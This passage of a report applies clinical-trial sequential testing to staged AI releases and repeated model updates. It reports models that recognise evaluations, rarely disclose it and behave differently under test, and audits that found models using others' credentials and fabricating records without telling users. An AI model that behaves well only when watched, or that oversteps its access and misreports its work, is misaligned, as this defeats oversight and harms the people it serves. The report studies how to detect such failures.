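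At Netflix, a bug once stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device. The sequential test detected it in 11 seconds, while the older method would have taken 30 minutes or longer. In another case, videos took longer to start, and the test detected this after about 65 seconds. Lindon and colleagues reject the average delay as a measure, because a new version could have the same average but a greater number of extremely long waits. Counting serious incidents avoids this problem by measuring the bad cases directly.

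Researchers have begun to apply the same mathematics to AI evaluation:

- *CELEUS* (2026) presents a method for estimating a language model's score on a fixed set of questions, with a confidence interval that stays valid however often the evaluator checks it. The method needed 54% to 62% fewer answers than existing ones to reach the same precision. Its guarantee requires a model that is fixed before anyone draws the questions.
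- *E-valuator* (2025) applies a sequential test to AI agents, using a score for each step to detect tasks that are going wrong. As *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains, the 5% limit is exact only if the distribution of scores is known. In practice researchers estimate it from a sample, which makes the guarantee slightly weaker.
- Zhou and colleagues allow an auditor to choose each test case after seeing the previous results. In their experiments the auditor could sometimes reach a conclusion after only 20 cases.

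*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues for monitoring models after release, with alarms for sudden changes in safety or in how often they refuse requests. None of these works describes an AI developer using such a test to decide whether to move a release to its next stage.

### Harms that are too rare or too large to count

At 2 to 6 incidents per 10,000 sessions, the committee soon has incidents to count. For rarer harms, it may see none for a long time. If the true rate is p, the chance of n sessions without an incident is about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is 3. So after n sessions without an incident, the committee can rule out only rates above 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three.

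Ruling out a harm rate of one per million sessions takes about 3 million sessions without an incident, or about 4.7 million if one incident occurs. A stage without incidents may be weak evidence about the next stage. After 100,000 sessions without an incident, the true rate could still be 3 per 100,000, which would cause 300 incidents over 10 million further sessions.

Some harms are too serious to monitor by counting incidents. The likelihood ratio can't reach 20 until there have been at least three incidents, and a committee can't wait for three attacks on a power grid. A drug trial can continue after a death, tragic as that is, but a release has already failed if it causes one catastrophe.

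The committee would have to count warning signs instead, such as attempts that a safeguard blocked or cases where someone bypassed one. These are surrogates, and a low count can mean either that the model is safe or that the monitors missed something. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour, and that blocking an action limits what the company can learn about how the model would behave without safeguards.

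OpenAI also has AI agents that search for serious failures by changing tasks and environments until a model misbehaves. They have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. These audits can reveal a harm that would take millions of ordinary sessions to appear, but they can't show how often it would happen in real use, because the agents look for difficult cases.

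Zhou and colleagues work out what an auditor can conclude from finding no failure modes. They define a failure mode as any sufficiently large group of cases in which the system's average score falls below a set standard. Passing the audit shows that the system is robust only if the auditor's method would eventually find any failure mode that exists, so a pass from a weak auditor proves very little.

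Checking incident rates by group is useful because the overall rate can hide a high rate in one group. If 1% of sessions involve a particular kind of request, and 1% of those end in a serious incident, they add only 1 incident per 10,000 sessions to the overall rate. The committee could clear the model while users making those requests face 50 times the baseline risk.

### No control group and no consent

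Unlike Netflix's canary tests, AI releases often lack a randomised control group. The cybersecurity experts who got Gemini 4 Carbon first presumably used it for different tasks from the subscribers who came later. If a model causes 2 incidents per 10,000 sessions among careful partners and 6 among the public, the committee would probably clear it on the partners' results. The committee might also pause a model that is no worse than its predecessor, because the new model attracted more demanding users, with whom the old one would also have caused 6 incidents per 10,000 sessions.

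When both models can do the same work, the developer could assign users at random to the new one or the old one. If the groups have equal numbers of sessions and the models are equally safe, each incident has a 50% chance of coming from the new model. If the new model causes three times as many incidents, the chance is 75%. So each incident from the new model multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.5, and each one from the old model halves it. Eight incidents in a row from the new model would raise the ratio above 20.

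This comparison doesn't require a baseline estimate, and it still works if the overall rate rises and falls with the time of day or the news, because those changes affect both groups equally. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops a sequential test of this kind for software errors. Lindon and colleagues mention such a test as an alternative to their error-count method, which assumes a steady pattern of events and may be less reliable in a long test.

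Randomisation can't help with a harm that only the new model can cause, since the old model's rate would be zero. OpenAI also compares models by having each one continue the same past conversation, after removing details that identify the user. This makes the tasks identical, but another language model has to simulate the responses of any tools, and inconsistencies in those responses can reveal that the situation is artificial.

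Patients in a trial also agree to take part. Users of a new AI model may have accepted its terms of service, but the people it could harm may not be users. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cyber test that Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in.

The US requires a monitoring committee for emergency research done without every patient's consent, and the reasoning behind that rule applies to AI releases too. People who can't refuse a risk, or leave when they learn more about it, need someone else to watch the results for them. A committee doesn't replace their consent, and statistics can't determine how much risk a company may impose on them.

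### When the model recognises the test

Unlike a drug, an AI model can often tell whether it is being tested. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports a 2025 study in which nine models tried to sort 1,000 transcripts into tests and real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. But it disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Evaluators who rely on a model to disclose that it recognises a test will therefore miss most cases in which it does. Anthropic has said its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps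 in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

Measurements of evaluation awareness also depend on the method. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that the ranking of models can change depending on which model produced the transcripts of real use. A prompt that works well for measuring one model's awareness can be nearly useless for another.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how well six OpenAI models respected warnings in a test and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

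The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to matter more than whether they recognised it as a test. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose moved the results in opposite directions. According to Infobae, models that correctly guessed the test was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions succeeded 22.8% of the time, perhaps because they mistook the warning for a malicious instruction. Hsu and Arnesen matched the tests to real situations only approximately, and six models are a small sample.

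For a staged release, the baseline should come from real sessions, since a rate measured in tests could be too high or too low. Tests are still useful for comparing models. OpenAI found that models that did better in one test also tended to do better in real use. But sometimes a test can't support any conclusion. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

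Infobae reports that the six models also said they were being tested in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases, so using real sessions doesn't completely remove the problem. A model that behaves better when it detects close monitoring could pass the small early stages and cause more incidents after a wide release, even with unchanged weights. The committee should therefore keep counting incidents after it clears a model, and restart the likelihood ratio at 1 for each new group of users so that good results with early users don't offset bad results with later ones.

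## Why retraining between looks breaks the error guarantee

When a model fails a test, its developer usually trains it further, often on the kind of task it failed, and tests it again. The second test therefore measures a different model from the first, whereas the second look of a trial adds patients to the same comparison.

An alpha spending function keeps false positives at 5% under conditions that a drug trial can usually meet. Retraining breaks them in different ways.

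### What retraining does to each condition

A spending function controls the error rate for one hypothesis about one treatment. Retraining changes the model's weights, so whether the new model fails the stated standard is a separate hypothesis. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) treats every modification as a separate model because a developer may change anything.

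A committee that keeps adding up results after the model is retrained can miss a bad update. Suppose a committee is comparing an acceptable rate of 2 serious incidents per 10,000 sessions with an intolerable rate of 6, and has seen 6 incidents in 30,000 sessions. The likelihood ratio is 3⁶ × e⁻¹², or about 1/220, so the model looks safe. The developer then replaces it with an update whose true rate is 6 per 10,000. If the committee restarts the ratio at 1, it will recommend a pause after about 13,000 sessions on average. If it carries the old ratio over, it will need about 34,000, and about a dozen more serious incidents will occur in the meantime.

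Retraining also leaves the committee without a clear information fraction. Suppose a release has five planned looks with an O'Brien-Fleming-type spending function. The developer retrains after the second look, and the committee collects one more block of data. The cutoff at the third look depends on which data the committee counts.

| What the committee counts | Information fraction | Cutoff for z |
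| --- | --- | --- |
| All three blocks, out of five | 60% | 2.68 |
| The new model's block, out of the three that remained after retraining | 33% | 3.71 |
| The new model's block, out of five planned for the new model | 20% | 4.88 |

The 2.68 cutoff is invalid because two of the three blocks came from another model. The other two cutoffs are valid for the new model, but using either one starts a new trial with its own 5% error allowance, so the 5% limit no longer applies to the release as a whole.

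The error guarantee also requires new data to be a fair sample, whatever the earlier looks showed. Patients who enrol in a trial after a look meet this condition, and so do new test items that evaluators draw at random. The old items don't, because the developer changed the model in response to them.

The designers have to choose the hypothesis and the spending function before anyone sees results. They can't name the retrained model in that plan, because the developer builds it only after seeing a result.

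### Five looks at one drug and one look at five models

Testing a series of retrained models on fresh data is like testing unrelated drugs, because the tests share no data. If five models are all unacceptable, the chance that at least one passes is 22.6%, compared with 14.2% for five looks at one ineffective drug. The gap grows with the number of tests.

The usual correction for repeated looks is therefore too weak for a series of retrained models. Pocock's boundary lowers the false-positive rate to 5% when the looks are all at the same drug, but the rate for the models stays above 5%.

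| Number of tests | p-value needed at each test | False positives, one useless drug | False approvals, separate unacceptable models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5% (no correction) | 14.2% | 22.6% |
| 5 | 1.58% (Pocock) | 5% | 7.7% |
| 20 | 5% (no correction) | 24.8% | 64.2% |
| 20 | 0.75% (Pocock) | 5% | 14.0% |

The last column is a worst case in which every model falls just short of the standard. Models that fall further short would pass less often.

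Each model tested on fresh items still has at most a 5% chance of a false approval, but the developer releases only the one that passes. Suppose one candidate in ten is acceptable, and the test approves 90% of acceptable models and 5% of unacceptable ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, 90 acceptable and 45 unacceptable models would pass. A developer that retrains until something passes would therefore have a one-in-three chance of releasing an unacceptable model.

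### Testing again on the same items

Reusing test items can be worse than either case. Suppose a model fails 8 of 100 safety tests, and the developer trains it on those eight until it gets them right. If it has learned only those eight answers, it will pass all 100 every time it is retested but still fail 8% of new tests. A model with that failure rate would pass all of 100 new tests only about once in 4,000 attempts.

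Keeping the test questions secret doesn't solve the problem if the developer sees the scores. Suppose 51 models answer 100 yes-or-no questions at random. The developer learns only each model's score and reverses all the answers of any model that scored below 50. The models now score about 54 on average, purely by luck. A majority vote of these models scores about 71 on the same questions, though 59 would normally be enough to conclude, at the 5% level, that a model is better than guessing. On new questions, the vote gets only about half right.

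The developer can overfit with even less information. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who learned only whether each change to a prediction model had passed. The developer made 50 changes and tested each at the 10% level on the same 100 cases. The original model was already the best possible, so every change was for the worse. At least one change passed in 75% of the simulations. By the end, the test results implied that performance had improved by at least 0.02 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average.

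Fifty tests on fresh cases could have led to a false approval even more often, up to 99.5% of the time. So reusing cases doesn't always raise the chance of at least one mistake, but it does make mistakes harder to discover, because a fluke comes back each time the same cases are used, whereas it would probably disappear at the next test on fresh ones. The simulated developer kept moving further in any direction that had passed, so the flukes accumulated.

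### Adaptive designs and the combination test

Medical trials can be changed partway through, but the changes need special statistical methods. The FDA's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019) defines an adaptive design as one that allows planned changes based on the trial's accumulating data, such as enlarging the trial, dropping a dose or restricting enrolment to the patients who seem to benefit. If a sponsor resizes a trial after seeing the treatment effect and then runs the usual final test, the false-positive rate can more than double.

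The statisticians Peter Bauer and Karl Köhne proposed one of the best-known solutions in 1994. Their combination test divides the trial into two stages with different patients and calculates a p-value for each stage. The sponsor rejects the null hypothesis if the product of the two p-values is at most 0.0087.

That number follows from the fact that, if a drug does nothing, each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance that the product of two such p-values is at most c is c(1 − ln c), which equals 5% when c is 0.0087. For a 2.5% test, c is 0.0038.

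Suppose the first stage gives a p-value of 0.10 and the second gives 0.05. Their product is 0.005, so the combined p-value is 0.005 × (1 − ln 0.005), or about 0.03. The sponsor can reject the null hypothesis, although the first result was not significant and the second only just was. A smaller p-value in the first stage would allow rejection with a larger one in the second.

| p-value in the first stage | Largest second-stage p-value that still rejects |
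| --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.017 |
| 0.10 | 0.087 |
| 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 0.0087 or less | Any |

The designers can change the second stage after seeing the first stage's results without exceeding the 5% limit on false positives. The second p-value comes only from new patients, so if the drug does nothing, that p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the first stage showed.

An AI developer could test model A, retrain it into model B, test B on fresh items and multiply the p-values. The arithmetic is valid, but the null hypothesis is that neither model meets the standard. Rejecting it shows only that at least one of them does, and that may be A, which the developer has already replaced.

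For example, if A's p-value is 0.005, the product is below the 0.0087 threshold even if B's p-value is 1. Suppose A is good enough to pass an ordinary one-sided 2.5% test nine times in ten, and B only just fails the standard. The combination test would then reject about 88% of the time, and a committee that read each rejection as approval of B would release an unacceptable model just as often.

To approve B, the committee needs a test of B alone. Nobody could test B in the first stage, so that test can use only the second-stage data. B needs a p-value of 5% or less on those data, even though A passed.

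Trials that choose between treatments partway through avoid this problem by studying all the candidates from the start. The FDA describes a trial of a human papillomavirus vaccine that randomly assigned people to one of three dose formulations or an existing vaccine. After an interim analysis, the trial continued with one of the three, which already had its own first-stage data. An AI developer could do the same with several finished models, but not with a model that it trains in response to the interim result.

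### What regulators allow

The FDA's 2019 guidance asks sponsors to settle the details of an adaptive design before the trial begins, including the timing of looks, the rule for making changes and the statistical method. It strongly discourages unplanned changes based on interim comparisons unless the sponsor has first discussed them with the agency or patients' safety is at stake. Even a planned change can be a problem, because results after it may differ from those before.

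Changing a trial based only on outside information, such as a side effect found in another study, doesn't affect the statistics. Similarly, a developer that retrains its model in response to a new attack published by outsiders hasn't adapted the model to its own test items, although the new model still needs its own evidence. But the FDA warns that it is very hard to establish that a change was based only on outside information if the sponsor has seen interim comparisons, and AI developers see all of their test results.

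The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and companies, endorsed a draft guideline on adaptive designs for public comment in June 2025. The FDA marked the US version, *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), as a draft and not for implementation. The draft covers only changes that the sponsor planned before the trial, so it excludes a new design that a committee proposes after seeing an unexpected result.

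Several of its recommendations would rule out retraining between looks:

- Sponsors should specify in advance every treatment that they might select.
- They should generally limit the number and complexity of changes in a trial meant to confirm that a treatment works. An adaptive design shouldn't replace the earlier trials that find the right dose.
- When the trial ends, they should consider whether results differed between stages, since an unexpected difference may affect how regulators interpret the trial.

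The draft also warns that the treatment with the best interim result will, on average, look better than it is. For instance, if a developer tests five equally good models and reports the highest score, that score will exceed the true value by about 1.2 standard errors on average. The developer can avoid this exaggeration by retesting the winner on fresh items.

Eglovitch (2026), in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, reports that drug companies and industry groups praised the draft guideline overall but objected to having to justify their use of adaptive designs. They disagree with regulators about how much explanation planned changes need.

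Some trials, such as PREVAIL II, which tested the Ebola drug ZMapp, allow other experimental drugs to be added as new arms while the trial runs. A new arm can share the control group, but it starts with no patients of its own, and results from other arms don't count as evidence for it. An AI developer could do the same by keeping an older model in use as a common control and comparing each retrained model with it, using only that model's own results.

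### When a company changes the drug

Drug makers also change their products' formulas or manufacturing processes. According to Feng and colleagues, companies have sometimes made changes with no medical benefit to extend a patent, keep competitors from making comparisons or sell a supposedly improved product. To prevent this, the FDA regulates changes through bridging studies, which connect the evidence for the old version to the new one.

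For an ordinary pill, this can be a small study that measures how much of the drug reaches the blood. The 90% confidence interval for the ratio between the new and old versions must usually lie between 80% and 125%. The company then doesn't have to repeat a trial like FLOW, because the same molecule at the same concentration should have the same effect.

The argument is harder to make for complicated products. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* lists a planned ICH annex on showing that advanced therapies, such as gene and cell treatments, remain comparable after manufacturing changes.

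If a bridging study can't connect the two versions, the company needs a new trial, which comes with a new error allowance. Medicine can tolerate the extra chance of a false positive because large trials are slow and expensive, so a company gets few attempts. Feng and colleagues point out that updating software is fast and easy. A developer that retrains every two weeks would have 26 attempts in a year, and with an allowance of 2.5% for each, the chance of at least one false approval would be 48%.

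### Could similar models share evidence?

Discarding earlier evidence after every update also has drawbacks. If a developer finds a dangerous flaw and fixes it in two days, a strict committee would delay the fixed version while the flawed one stays in use. And a model that differs slightly from one with a good record over 100,000 sessions is surely more likely to be safe than an unknown model. The best argument for sharing evidence between versions is that ignoring it slows releases without always making them safer.

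Feng and colleagues turned part of this argument into a method. They expect successive versions of a model to be highly correlated because the versions share much of their training data and a similar training process. Similar models tend to pass or fail the same test items. Testing five identical models would produce a false approval 5% of the time, compared with 22.6% for five independent tests. To use this correlation, the developer must write down an exact update procedure before the first test, including which data it will use, how much, and how it will choose the training settings. The closer the actual updates stay to the procedure, the smaller the correction for repeated testing.

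This method makes the correction less severe, but every update still has to pass its own test. Counting the old model's record as evidence for the new one is a larger step. The FDA's 2019 guidance mentions Bayesian designs that borrow information from earlier trials, and a committee could similarly count the old model's sessions at reduced weight. If the old model had 6 incidents in 30,000 sessions and the new one had 6 in its first 10,000, the new model's observed incident rate would be three times as high.

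| Weight given to the old model's sessions | Estimated rate per 10,000 sessions |
| --- | --- |
| Full | 3.0 |
| Half | 3.6 |
| One tenth | 5.1 |
| None | 6.0 |

The weight determines whether the new model looks close to the acceptable rate of 2 or has reached the intolerable rate of 6. Developers could get almost any answer they wanted by picking the weight after seeing the incidents, so they would have to choose it beforehand and justify it with evidence about how much updates of this kind change a model's behaviour.

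AI has no accepted equivalent of a drug's concentration in the blood, a single measurement that would show two versions behave alike. A new version can match its predecessor on most tests and still be worse in one area, as GPT-6.2 Astra was at reporting obstacles. A comparison of versions would therefore have to cover the specific harm that the committee is counting, using test items that the developer hadn't used in retraining.

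The developer's past updates could provide the evidence. The developer would compare incident rates before and after each update and count how often the rate rose by more than a preset limit, such as 50%. The sample size is the number of updates, however many sessions each one had. If none of 20 past updates exceeded the limit, the chance that the next one does could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 updates in a row within the limit, all made by the same procedure as the next one.

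## Testing a series of updated models while limiting false approvals

A developer that updates its model every few weeks could test each version against the previous one and accept a small loss of safety each time. Suppose the first version causes 2 serious incidents per 10,000 sessions, and an update passes if its rate is no more than 50% above its predecessor's. Three updates could raise the rate to 3, then 4.5, then 6.75. Each update would correctly pass under this rule, but the final rate would exceed the intolerable rate of 6 from the earlier example.

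Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep. It can happen when each non-inferiority trial in a series compares a new drug with the latest one that passed. Updates to medical software can cause the same decline. An alpha spending function can't limit the errors in such a series because each retrained model is a new hypothesis, so statisticians who study medical software have developed other methods.

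### How small losses add up

Feng and colleagues (2019) simulated software that sorts patients into two groups, such as sick and healthy. They tracked its sensitivity, the share of sick people it identifies, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. An update was acceptable if neither measure was more than 5 percentage points below the reference model's and at least one was higher.

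In one simulation, the developer alternated between updates that lost 2.5 points of sensitivity and gained 1.25 points of specificity, and updates that lost 2.5 points of specificity and gained 1.25 points of sensitivity. Each update was acceptable compared with its predecessor, but every pair left both measures 1.25 points lower. In another simulation, the proposed models improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement.

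The table compares six approval policies over 50 runs of each simulation. An approval is bad if the update is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved model. The table gives the average number of bad approvals in the worst window of 15 steps.

| Policy | Steady decline: bad approvals | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Ups and downs: bad approvals | Ups and downs: final sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
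| Never update | 0 | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% |
| Approve everything | Not reported | Not reported | 15.00 | 71.1% |
| Compare with the last approved model | 1.18 | 71.5% | 0.02 | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original model | 0.06 | 77.9% | 6.30 | 74.9% |
| Limit the number of bad approvals | 0 | 77.8% | 0 | 79.9% |
| Limit bad approvals relative to improvements | 0 | 77.7% | 0 | 79.9% |

Comparing each update with the last approved model let sensitivity fall by about 7 points, although no single test allowed a loss of more than 5. Comparing each update with the original model prevented most of this decline, because a model that was worse on both measures could no longer pass. But in the other simulation the original model was weak, so later models could get much worse and still beat it. An AI developer that tests each release only against a two-year-old model would have the same problem.

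The policies with error limits avoided both failures. With no bad approvals in fifty runs, the true rate could still be as high as 6% per run, but Feng and colleagues also proved that the limits hold as long as the tests use new data and the patient population stays the same.

### Limiting errors over a long series

A developer can limit bad approvals by capping the number expected in a window of recent steps. Feng and colleagues used a cap of 0.2 and a window of 15 steps, so the chance of at least one bad approval in any window is at most 20%. This limit is much looser than the 5% used in a drug trial, but it covers many updates.

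To prevent bio-creep, the policy compares each update with every model it approved earlier, starting with the oldest and continuing only if the update passes. Each test can use the update's full error allowance. A bad update can be approved only if it passes the test against the first model it is unacceptable against, and the chance of that is at most the allowance.

The size of the allowance comes from alpha-investing, a method that keeps a running balance of alpha. The developer starts with a balance of 0.2, and testing each update reduces it by the allowance used. That amount is added back once the tests have been over for more than 15 steps. A developer that proposes an update at every step can therefore use a little over 1% per update in the long run.

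Without a window, the developer would never regain the error budget it used on earlier updates. If it used half of its remaining budget on each update, the first would be tested at a significance level of 10% and the tenth at only 0.02%. Soon almost no update could pass, however good it was, a problem statisticians call alpha-death.

The other policy lets the developer earn more alpha by making real improvements. An approved model becomes a benchmark if tests show it is better than the previous benchmark. The policy limits the expected number of bad approvals divided by one plus the expected number of new benchmarks. With a limit of 0.2, a developer that has found no new benchmark in the window can spend 0.2 in total. One new benchmark raises this to 0.4, and two raise it to 0.6. Feng and colleagues count benchmarks instead of approvals because a developer could collect any number of approvals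 by switching back and forth between two equally good models. A separate limit covers false benchmarks.

These limits delay good updates. In a simulation where each proposed update was 4 points better on both measures, all the policies that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of about 80%. But the average sensitivity over the whole period was 79.0% when the policy approved everything, 77.1% when it compared each update with the last approved model, and 75.3% when it limited the number of bad approvals. If the updates fix dangerous flaws, the delay exposes users to those flaws for longer.

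### Telling the developer only pass or fail

All of these policies need new test data for every update. When test cases are expensive, a developer will want to reuse them, which can hide the decline it is trying to prevent. In a 2022 simulation by Feng and colleagues, the developer approved at least one inferior model in 75% of 400 runs, even though it learned only whether each update had passed. Using stricter thresholds with the same pass-or-fail reporting brought the rate down to the intended 10%.

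Pass-or-fail reporting makes those thresholds possible because it limits how the developer can react. There is one possible first model, two possible second models (one if the first passes and another if it fails), and four possible third models. A series of T tests therefore has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵀ⁻¹ = 2ᵀ − 1 possible hypotheses, which form a tree.

The developer will follow only one path through the tree, but the tester can correct in advance for every hypothesis in it. The simplest method is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the error allowance equally among the hypotheses. With three tests and a total allowance of 10%, each of the seven hypotheses gets 1.4%. With 15 tests, each of the 32,767 hypotheses gets 0.0003%.

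Most of that allowance goes to models that nobody will ever build. Feng and colleagues recover part of it by recycling alpha, which means that when an update passes, its share of the allowance moves to the tests that follow. This is safe because the limit applies to the chance of making at least one false approval. A correct approval uses up none of that chance, and once a false approval has happened, further ones don't count again.

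In the simulations, 80% of a successful update's share went to the next test. If that test failed, the one after it received 80% of what was left, and so on. The tester can also give larger starting shares to the paths the developer is most likely to take.

Feng and colleagues then accounted for the similarity between successive models. Their most elaborate method also accounts for an update procedure that the developer writes down in advance. This procedure generates a series of hypothetical models for comparison. The developer never releases these models or learns how they performed, since knowing their performance would add more branches to the tree.

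A simulation measured how many good updates each method would approve when a developer kept refitting its model as more data arrived, with 15 tests on the same 800 cases.

| Method | Average number of approvals in 15 tests |
| --- | --- |
| Bonferroni correction | 2 |
| Recycled alpha | 4.5 |
| Recycled alpha, allowing for similarity between tested models | 5 |
| Recycled alpha, allowing for similarity to a written update plan | 5.5 |

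Recycling accounts for most of the gain. The final model scored 0.80 with the written plan and 0.75 under Bonferroni (guessing scores 0.5). The ranking was the same in a test of models that predict dangerously low blood pressure, which used 500 real intensive-care admissions, but the differences were smaller.

### What the correction costs in data

The amount of test data needed is proportional to (z₁ + z₂)², where z₁ is the cutoff for passing and z₂ depends on the power. For one test at a one-sided 5% level with 80% power, this is (1.645 + 0.842)², or about 6.2. Ten updates give a tree of 1,023 hypotheses, so a Bonferroni correction lowers the level for each test to 0.005% and raises the cutoff to 3.90. This gives (3.90 + 0.842)², or about 22.4, so each test needs 3.6 times as much data as a single uncorrected test.

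The alternative is to collect a fresh test set for every update and divide the 5% among the updates. The table shows how much data each approach needs in total, as a multiple of the data needed for one test.

| Updates | Hypotheses in the tree | One set, reused with pass-or-fail reports | A fresh set for every update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 3.6 | 19 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 6.2 | 43 |
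| 50 | About 10¹⁵ | 13.6 | 125 |

If one test takes 1,000 expert-graded answers, a developer could test ten updates with 3,600 answers by reusing questions, or with 19,000 by using fresh ones. For language models, reusing questions saves the work of writing them and deciding on correct answers. If experts grade every response by hand, they must still grade each new model's responses to the old questions.

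Reuse also requires the developer to fix the number of updates in advance and never see the questions, so someone else has to store them and run the tests. A reused set becomes outdated if users start asking for things it doesn't cover.

### Developers who need to know what went wrong

A safety team that learns only that its model failed may not know what to fix. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that developers often want more detail, such as p-values and confidence intervals, but every extra detail adds branches to the tree.

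If the tester reports a score rounded to a whole percentage, each test has 101 possible results instead of two, and testing ten updates on one reused set takes 16 times the data of a single test. Using fresh sets takes 19 times the data, so reuse saves little. If the developer learns which questions the model got wrong, this kind of correction fails, because each added question doubles the number of possible reports, so no test set is large enough.

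Another approach is to report inexact scores. In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout, a test set that developers can use repeatedly because they never see exact results. If a model's score on the holdout is close to its score on the training data, the developer learns only that the two scores agree. Otherwise, the developer receives the holdout score with random noise added.

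The earlier example of 51 models that guess at random shows the benefit and the drawback of adding noise to reported scores. A developer that saw exact scores could combine those models to get about 71 of 100 questions right by luck. If each reported score had a typical random error of 20 points, the same method would get about 55 right. But the noise would also make an honest improvement of 10 points very hard to detect. According to Feng and colleagues, methods that add noise need either test sets that are too large for many uses or very large amounts of noise.

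A more practical solution is to repair a model using one set of data and approve it using another. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) describes a procedure in which developers can study the development data as closely as they like, then freeze a candidate and test it on separate data. If the candidate fails, the old model stays in use, and a repaired version needs new data or a testing plan that the developer wrote beforehand.

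Zhang and colleagues simulated a search through 100 harmful candidates that reused the approval data. Without correction, the search released a harmful candidate in 97.5% of simulated trials. Correcting for the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%.

### Many outcomes and changing users

The 2019 simulations evaluated diagnostic software on two measures. A general-purpose AI model needs to refuse dangerous requests, stay within its instructions, report its work honestly and perform well in many languages, so an update could improve its average performance while making one of these worse.

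Zhang and colleagues require an update to pass a separate non-inferiority test on every outcome. Each test can use the full 5% error rate, because an update that is unacceptable on any outcome can be released only if it passes that outcome's test by chance, which happens at most 5% of the time.

However, good updates are less likely to pass. If there are 20 independent outcomes and an acceptable update has an 80% chance of passing each test, it has only a 1.2% chance of passing all 20. Raising that chance to 80% requires about 2.5 times as much data for each outcome. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with a public dataset of digits, the procedure kept the old model every time because there was too little data to approve an update.

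A developer could avoid this problem by releasing every update unless a test finds significant harm, but that would be much more dangerous. In a simulation with 32 outcomes and 512 cases for each, this kind of rule released a harmful update 99.7% of the time, compared with 2.6% for the non-inferiority rule. The first rule became easier to pass as the number of outcomes grew, because it required stronger evidence of harm on each one.

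Changes in the users are harder to handle. Feng and colleagues simulated a population that shifted over time, so that an update could look better than the current model for a while despite being worse on average. Their policy for limiting the number of bad approvals approved an average of 0.8 of these updates per run, compared with 0.02 when the ranking of the models stayed constant. They recommend checking that rankings are reasonably stable before using such a policy.

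Tests of an updated model need data from the kind of users who will receive it, which is hard to ensure in a staged release because the users change at each stage. An update that beats its predecessor among software engineers may be worse for the general public, and correcting for repeated testing does not make up for unrepresentative data.

### Recent tests for AI updates

Accepting every update that improves a test score often lets through updates that don't improve the model, even when the models are simple. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, applied this rule to conventional classifiers on five collections of datasets. Between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates were no better, or worse, on new data. The share was 38% to 64% among updates that gained half a percentage point or less, and at most 4% among those that gained more than two points. Choosing updates on one part of the data,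 judging them on another, and requiring a minimum gain reduced the overall share to 1.7% or less.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) reduces the number of human labels needed, because an update can't affect accuracy on questions where both versions give the same answer. If the versions disagree on at most 1% of questions, their accuracy differs by at most one percentage point, and nobody has to check any answers. This was enough to approve the update without labels in 56% of the tests of harmless updates. When labels were needed, the median was 327, compared with 2,906 for a method that ignored disagreement. A single error budget can cover an unlimited series of updates.

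The language models in Balachandran's experiments had up to 1.4 billion parameters and classified text. The guarantee doesn't cover open-ended answers that a judge has to grade. Two versions of a chatbot will rarely write the same reply word for word, so they would count as disagreeing on almost every prompt.

Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, use one language model to judge another and correct the judge's verdicts with human labels. The tester can stop as soon as the evidence shows that an update is better, worse or within a set tolerance. The error limit holds whenever the tester stops, as with the likelihood ratio for staged releases.

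Zhou and colleagues found that asking people to check mainly the answers the judge is unsure about can waste labels. This method rarely checks answers the judge is confident about, so each one it does check has to stand for many others. Because a single confident mistake would then change the estimate a lot, the test has to proceed cautiously. The method needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. Zhou and colleagues' own method checks confident judgements more often. It limits the error for one update, so a developer testing a series of updates would still have to divide its error allowance among them.

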